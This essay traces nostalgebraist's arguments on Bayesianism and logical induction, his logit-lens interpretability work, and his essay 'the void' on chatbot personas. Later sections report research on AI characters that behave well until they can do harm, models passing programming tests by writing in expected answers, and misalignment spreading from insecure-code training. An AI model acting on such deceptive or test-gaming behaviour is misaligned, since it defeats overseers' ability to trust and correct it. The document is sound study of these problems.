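Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every program that might be producing the observations, so no computable hypothesis is missing. Each extra binary digit in a program halves its weight. No computer can calculate this prior, partly because there is no general way to find out whether a program will ever finish. People therefore have to get their priors from somewhere else, and two careful people may choose different ones. Enough shared evidence will usually bring them to agree, provided that neither ruled out the truth at the start. They won't have that much evidence for a question like the one about California in 2100, so it is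 hard to see what would make one answer "exactly right".

Another of the essay's headings is "It's just regularization, dude". Regularisation means pulling extreme estimates towards moderate ones when there isn't much data. If a coin lands heads three times out of three, the raw estimate of its chance of heads is 100%. Add ten imaginary tosses, five of them heads, and the estimate becomes 8/13, or 62%. A Bayesian with a suitable prior gets the same figure. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Economists argue about Bayes* (2013), wrote approvingly that in many problems Bayes is about "pulling unreasonable, noisy estimates down to something sensible". This is a good argument for weak Bayesianism but gives little support to the strong kind, because the imaginary tosses improve the estimate whether or not they represent anybody's beliefs.

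The essay's last topic is "Occam factors", the way Bayesian arithmetic rewards simple hypotheses. A vague hypothesis spreads its probability over more outcomes, so it gives less to the one that happens. With a fair coin, any particular sequence of ten tosses has a probability of 1/1,024. If the chance of heads could equally well be anything from 0 to 100%, a sequence with five heads has a probability of only 1/2,772, so the data favour the fair coin by 2.7 to 1. But that advantage almost disappears if the chance of heads could only lie between 45% and 55%, so the size of the reward depends on the prior too.

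### What logical induction proves

MIRI's own researchers were working on the logical part of the problem. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains that the laws of probability require a perfect Bayesian to know all of mathematics already. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. A claim can't be less probable than another claim that implies it, so the Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this difficulty by 1950.

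Their solution treats probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Prices change from day to day as proofs arrive. A reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. A strategy is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. This is a weaker version of the ban on Dutch books, because it applies only to bookmakers with limited computing power.

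Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this condition and prove that much follows from the condition. In the limit, the reasoner's beliefs are perfectly consistent. If distant digits of π are hard to predict, the reasoner learns to give each a 10% chance of being a 7. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, gives the example of a brilliant mathematician, such as Ramanujan, whose conjectures keep turning out to be true. A logical inductor would learn to trust the mathematician's new conjectures long before it could check them.

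The guarantees are much less useful to a reasoner with a deadline. The paper also proves that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if you change its prices on any finite number of days, so its prices for the first billion days could be nonsense. The algorithm in the paper starts more sensibly than that, but the paper gives only poor bounds on how quickly it improves. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

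Nostalgebraist did not think logical inductors fixed the problem he had described, but he took the existence of such research as proof that the problem was real. He was right, although the research also means that some of the people he was criticising had taken the problem seriously.

### Rationality as search

Late in 2018, MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* discussed agents that are part of the world they reason about. It acknowledged that AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent based on Solomonoff's prior, defines rationality only by making the agent much bigger than its world. It called for a theory of smaller agents with foundations as strong as those of Bayesianism. Nostalgebraist replied in a comment that became a LessWrong post, *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* He thought no theory of the usual type could do this.

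Theories of that type begin with a set S of strategies that an agent could carry out. Experience gives some evidence of which ones work, so the theorist defines a rule R that searches all of S and follows the best strategy, or an average that favours the successful ones. R should do about as well as anything in S, but it usually isn't in S itself, because searching all of S isn't practical. For Solomonoff, S contains strategies that a computer can carry out, and R is uncomputable. In logical induction, S contains efficient strategies and R is allowed to take longer.

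Any robot you can build follows a single strategy in S. If the robot would do better by averaging several models of the world, and has the computing power to do it, then some strategy in S already includes that averaging. R adds only a search that no robot can do. Nostalgebraist compared R to the advice to consult every possible chess player and weight their moves by past performance. A very good player will make similar moves just by being that good, without consulting anybody.

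One critic pointed to chess programs. Perfect play means following every line to the end of the game, which is infeasible, but a program that looks a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning plays quite well. Nostalgebraist replied that many different methods approach the same ideal, and that the ideal can't explain why some of them are good when you stop early. He used series for π to show this. For example, 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − … and 3 + 4/(2×3×4) − 4/(4×5×6) + … both converge to π, but after five terms the first gives 3.34 and the second gives 3.1397. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that approximating an ideal is enough to make a method work. The critic could still say that the ideal gave programmers a procedure to shorten.

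Two other replies made nostalgebraist's argument less general. One commenter observed that Solomonoff's rule belongs to the class of prediction rules that it averages over, so it isn't always true that R stands outside S. But that class includes rules that no computer can run, so this doesn't help the robot. Another commenter mentioned versions of AIXI that can exist alongside equally powerful agents and learn to play well against them. Nostalgebraist hadn't known of these results and accepted that they mattered. He narrowed his claim to say that such a theory can explain why this kind of AIXI is well designed, but not why a real robot is.

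A more sympathetic commenter suggested a Bayesianism for limited minds, with extra operations for adding and removing hypotheses. You could then honestly say that you hadn't given an idea a high probability because you hadn't thought of it. This is probably the best answer to the problem of missing hypotheses, but nobody in the discussion explained how the new operations would work, and they would be the difficult part of the reasoning. Nostalgebraist made the same complaint about ideal theories generally, with a "hydration theory" of rationality, which says to do the most rational thing and remember to drink water. Rational people mostly obey it, but the first half accounts for all of the theory's success. He added that "we didn't get neural networks from Bayesian first principles". *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a later LessWrong post, similarly argues that people in statistics generally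 find a technique that works and only afterwards ask whether it is Bayesian.

### An engine nobody can build

In a defence published after nostalgebraist's essay, Yudkowsky argued that Bayes's theorem is a law rather than a recipe. He compared it to the Carnot cycle, the ideal heat engine of thermodynamics. Nobody can build one, but it sets a limit on the efficiency of every real engine. Between a boiler at 500 kelvin and surroundings at 300, no engine can turn more than 1 − 300/500, or 40%, of the heat into work. An engineer whose engine converts 30% therefore knows that it can improve by at most 10 percentage points at those temperatures.

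This answers the complaint that an ideal is useless because nobody can reach it, but not the one about California. The engineer can measure both temperatures, but someone thinking about 2100 can't write down the hypotheses and the relations between them, so there may be no definite fact about how far they fall short of the ideal. Nostalgebraist added that putting a problem into Bayesian form takes time and memory, and a reasoner has to decide whether to use them that way.

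Where a problem is small enough to write down, the law does help. One defender pointed out that your present belief in a claim A should equal the average of what you expect to believe after seeing whether E is true:

P(A) = P(A|E)P(E) + P(A|not E)P(not E)

If you expect to be more confident next week, whatever happens, you should be more confident now. You can check this with one claim and one piece of evidence. Nostalgebraist himself found it useful to say that a decision wasn't worth it unless some probability exceeded 97%. The two sides differed mainly about how often this kind of reasoning applies. The defender's "very rough guess" was that Bayesian thinking helps with 50–80% of difficult questions about what to believe, and nobody had a way to check it.

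Copying an ideal reasoner can also make a limited one reason worse. In *Against strong bayesianism*, a later LessWrong dialogue, one speaker notes that ideal Bayesians never change their minds because of old evidence, and asks whether people should imitate them. The other says this would be silly, since ignoring old evidence only makes sense for someone who has already worked out all its consequences.

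## What did later discussion of AI take from these writers?

Evidence that these bloggers influenced a later sceptic would be a citation, a link, an acknowledged debt or a recorded reply, since people can make similar arguments without having read them. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk given in Zagreb and published on his website, Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski suggested that a mind much smarter than ours might become obsessed with the danger of hyperintelligence "and spend all its time blogging about that". Su3su2u1 had called MIRI a producer of fan fiction and blog posts two years earlier, but the similarity alone doesn't show that Cegłowski drew on him. The debt Cegłowski acknowledges is to Scott Alexander, who had written about reading a series of crank histories and finding each convincing, although they contradicted each other. Alexander concluded that he couldn't trust his own reaction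 to a persuasive argument.

### A review that people still recommend

People still read the archive of su3su2u1's blog. In or after August 2025, a user of a forum that mocks LessWrong compiled a list of links about HPMOR and put su3su2u1's archived review at the top.

Su3su2u1's criticisms also came up on LessWrong, in response to an interview with Yudkowsky about the novel posted there that year. One reader left a very long comment and said that many of its criticisms reflected parts of what su3su2u1 had written long before. The reader repeated the complaint that Harry's failures have no consequences for him, and added that the final battle is weak because a prophecy causes it, when it should have come from a real disagreement between Harry and Voldemort. The reader admitted that fans of the book found su3su2u1's "obviously sneery commentary" hard to read, and recommended a review by the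 writer Alexander Wales instead. The interviewer, who had missed the original arguments, enjoyed the comment and offered to try to get answers from Yudkowsky.

"Reflected" may mean only that the reader agreed with su3su2u1. Both traces also concern the novel, not the argument about MIRI's papers. Without any posts by argumate on these subjects, there is no influence to trace.

### Halfway through the network

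Nostalgebraist's influence is much easier to trace, because researchers cited his work on language models. LessWrong included his essay *human psycholinguists: a critical appraisal* in a best-of book, alongside pieces by Yudkowsky, Alexander and Christiano. His LessWrong profile lists posts on AI from 2020 to 2026, although he introduces himself there as a fiction writer with "opinions about AI and stuff, sometimes".

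The most widely used of these posts is *interpreting GPT* (2020), which introduced the "logit lens", a way of looking inside a language model partway through its computation. Nostalgebraist examined GPT-2, which is now outdated, but later models work in broadly the same way.

GPT-2 divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257. In the version he mostly discussed, each token becomes a list of 1,600 numbers. The list passes through 48 layers, each of which changes it a little. At the end, the model multiplies the list by a large table of numbers, W, to get a score (a "logit") for every token in the vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%.

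Nostalgebraist applied this last step early. If hₖ is the list of numbers after layer k, the lens gives

pₖ = softmax(W · norm(hₖ))

where "norm" rescales the numbers to a standard size. After the last layer, this is essentially the model's real prediction. After layer 12 or 33, it gives the prediction the model would make if it had to stop there.

Nobody had trained the middle layers to make sense when read this way, but they often did. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 the abstract of the paper on its successor, GPT-3. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", a middle layer's top prediction was "oreceptor", and later layers predicted the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top prediction was "million" early on and a comma at the end, though the correct word was "billion". In general, the top prediction in the first few layers was nonsense or a word of the right type. It then improved gradually,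 often getting close to the final prediction long before the last layer.

He offered two reasons why this works. Each layer adds to the numbers it receives, so by default they keep the same meaning from one layer to the next. Training also penalises the sum of the squares of the model's weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. If ten layers share a change of size 1 equally, the squares add up to 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, compared with 1 if a single layer makes the whole change.

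What surprised him was that the original token seemed to vanish after the first layer. He had measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of probabilities:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

A commenter called Gurkenglas pointed out that this isn't a distance, since it depends on which set comes first. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the value is 0.51 in one order and 0.37 in the other. Nostalgebraist drew new plots that compared each layer with the input and found that the original token often stayed among the top few hundred or few thousand candidates. He added the correction to the post.

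A larger correction came from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which builds on the logit lens and cites him for it. The paper reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for some other models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one example from GPT-Neo, nothing readable appeared before layer 21. The project's documentation, *Tuned Lens*, explains that the numbers may be rotated, shifted or stretched between layers, so the final step misreads them. The remedy is to train a small translator for each layer, which multiplies the list by a matrix Aₖ and adds a correction bₖ before the final step:

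qₖ = softmax(W · norm(Aₖhₖ + bₖ))

Training adjusts Aₖ and bₖ to make the KL divergence between this prediction and the model's final one as small as possible.

Nostalgebraist had anticipated this weakness. He wrote in his original post that if a model rotated its numbers at every layer, it could do exactly the same computation but the lens would fail. In 2021 he tried the lens on GPT-Neo and reported that a different final step helped a great deal with some models. The tuned lens has a different drawback, which is that its trained translator may do some of the computation that the remaining layers would have done. A good prediction from it shows that the information was present at that layer, but not necessarily that the model already favoured that word.

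By July 2026 dozens of LessWrong posts had linked to *interpreting GPT*, including recent ones on extracting secrets from language models and on auditing models with hidden behaviours. A few of the links are from nostalgebraist himself, and one is from an essay that argues against most of the reasons given for doing interpretability research. Even without those links, the post's influence is clear.

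### A character nobody wrote

In June 2025, nostalgebraist published *the void*, a Tumblr essay of about 17,000 words on what a chatbot is. He argued that developers had trained language models to play a character and had left most of that character undefined.

Developers first train a model to continue existing text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, not knowing that he wants the job himself. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what both of them want. Developers then give the model a conversation between a user and an AI assistant, and it writes the assistant's lines. When Anthropic's researchers did this in 2021, they started with fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant was helpful. Further training, called post-training,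 rewards the kind of answers the developers like.

When this began, no such assistants existed, so the model's training data contained nothing written by one. The character was described as helpful, honest and harmless, which defined its job but left the model to fill in the rest. Nostalgebraist thought the model drew on science-fiction robots and, later, on what people wrote about earlier chatbots. Each generation of chatbots then left more text for training the next.

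nostalgebraist thought AI safety researchers were making things worse by spending years describing assistants that seem obedient but secretly plan to turn on humanity. He thought a model trained on this writing may learn that such behaviour is typical of AI assistants. He traced the fear of secret, inhuman goals partly to "an odd fad in the SF rationalist community" in 2016, when people there talked about "optimization demons". David Krueger, an AI researcher, found this uncharitable. He suspected that the void was just a familiar problem, in which training doesn't specify a goal precisely enough and the model learns a different one.

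Some readers thought nostalgebraist wanted people to stop discussing the danger. He said he didn't, since the text was already public and the question was what to do next. In the comments on *the void*, he suggested that developers decide what sort of being they want and write it as carefully as a novelist would. He also suggested that they tell it that it is an AI whose character people designed, and that they describe AI going well in as much detail as they already describe disaster. One reader replied that the companies had left the character thin because they didn't feel entitled to decide what a new person should be like.

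### Does it matter what a model has read?

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with nearly everything in the essay except its worry about safety research. Using a toy model with one good character and one bad one, he guessed that more discussion of dangerous AI might shift the odds between them by "a couple bits", or a factor of about four. He argued that post-training applies vastly more pressure than that, so it would decide which character won.

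Another commenter replied that many different characters would behave well in post-training, including some that were only pretending. Suppose one candidate is openly bad, one is good, and one behaves well only until it has a chance to do harm. If each of 100 training examples halves the odds of the openly bad character, its odds fall by a factor of about 10³⁰. The other two give identical answers, so the odds between them don't change, and the factor of four from pretraining remains. This is Bayesian arithmetic, which nostalgebraist would treat with care, and Vivek Hebbar warned in the same discussion that real training might be very un-Bayesian. Hebbar still thought that Hubinger's point could at best halve the worry.

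Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experimental study by Tice and others, which found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to a model's early training data made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. This supports nostalgebraist's claim that the effect of such descriptions can survive post-training, though Hubinger expected post-training to keep getting heavier.

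Sam Marks, also of Anthropic, had a more practical objection. Developers sometimes reward bad behaviour by accident, for example when a model passes a programming test by writing in the expected answers. This may teach the model to play the character of a cheat, even if its training data includes many pleasant stories. Marks mentioned the possibility of telling the model during training that it had permission to cheat, and called this sort of idea "a bit crazy", but it worked in two later studies from 2025. Training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This doesn't happen if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because the assistant is then doing what the user asked and the code is no longer a sign of bad character.

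The pseudonymous writer janus worried more about how developers correct a character. Later models were trained on text about Sydney, a troublesome persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Janus argued that if developers penalise every mention of Sydney, a model may learn to hide what it knows, and this habit may spread. Janus thought it would be better to teach the model to acknowledge Sydney and explain why it is different.

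Other readers doubted that the void was unique to machines. Richard Ngo thought that people, too, start with a few vague ideas about themselves, such as "I'm polite", and fill in the details as they go. Kind (2025), in *Humans Are Voids Too*, similarly pointed to improvising actors and to people who talk differently in different company. But a person has a body and memories that carry over between conversations, both of which the assistant of 2021 lacked.

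Chris Leong thought the void was already shrinking, because companies now write long descriptions of how their models should behave. One of these is Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which Marks and colleagues describe as partly an attempt to create a new kind of AI character. Nostalgebraist had a less encouraging impression, writing in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* in April 2026 that the characters seemed to be getting less coherent "in a certain sense", even as the models became more capable.

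### Frank, Abraham Lincoln and a test

If the problem is that nobody wrote the character properly, a model that imitates a real person should be more consistent. One commenter suggested Abraham Lincoln, and another thought of Frank, nostalgebraist's Tumblr bot.

Nostalgebraist explained why Frank was a poor test. The first versions used GPT-2 and learned from his blog, so they sounded a little like him but made little sense. He later moved to better models, ending with Llama 1, and added so many other people's posts that his own became "a pinch of salt in an ocean". For each post, the bot produced about ten candidates and picked one with the help of several programs, the most important of which predicted how many likes and reblogs it would get. This made Frank funny, but she contradicted herself about her own traits from one post to the next. (These programs worked best when they read the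 model's middle layers, so the bot also gave him practical experience of what those layers contain.)

### What the laboratories cited

At least one laboratory paper cites nostalgebraist's essay *the void*. Marks and colleagues argue that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They don't claim the idea is original, and they list six earlier sources, of which *the void* is the most recent. Nostalgebraist can't have originated the idea, because janus had published a version of it in 2022. The citation shows that Anthropic's researchers regarded his essay as a significant statement of the idea, as Marks had already said in the comments. Anthropic's announcement, *persona selection model*, mentions only "ideas discussed by many others". An explainer for general readers, *llms roleplay characters*,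 recommends *the void* alongside janus's essay and Anthropic's paper.

The paper also gives an example of a model filling in its character from old stories. The researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model finished the sentence with "making paperclips". They thought it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded this stock goal. The researchers' opening called for a secret goal and the model supplied the obvious one, so the result doesn't mean that Claude wanted paperclips.

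Another experiment suggests that post-training does more than choose a character. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user was about to toss a coin, with heads meaning an easy probability question and tails meaning writing a program to poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message rather than reply as the Assistant, yet it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many such cases, the same model before post-training usually gave each side about 50%. Marks and colleagues list several possible explanations, including that the Assistant's preferences influence everything the model writes. They remain unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all of the model's goals.

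In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), Yazan, of Leiden University, takes the void as the starting point for an experiment. Yazan asked four models which of two qualities a future update should improve, for all 496 pairs of 32 qualities. Honesty won 84% of its comparisons on average and pride only 10%. Qualities related to self-understanding came just behind the moral ones, which Yazan interprets as the persona asking to understand itself. But for two of the models, nearly half of the clear choices flipped when the options swapped places. Yazan also didn't test any models from before post-training, so the results can't show whether this apparent wish for self-knowledge comes from the text the models read or from the training that made them assistants.
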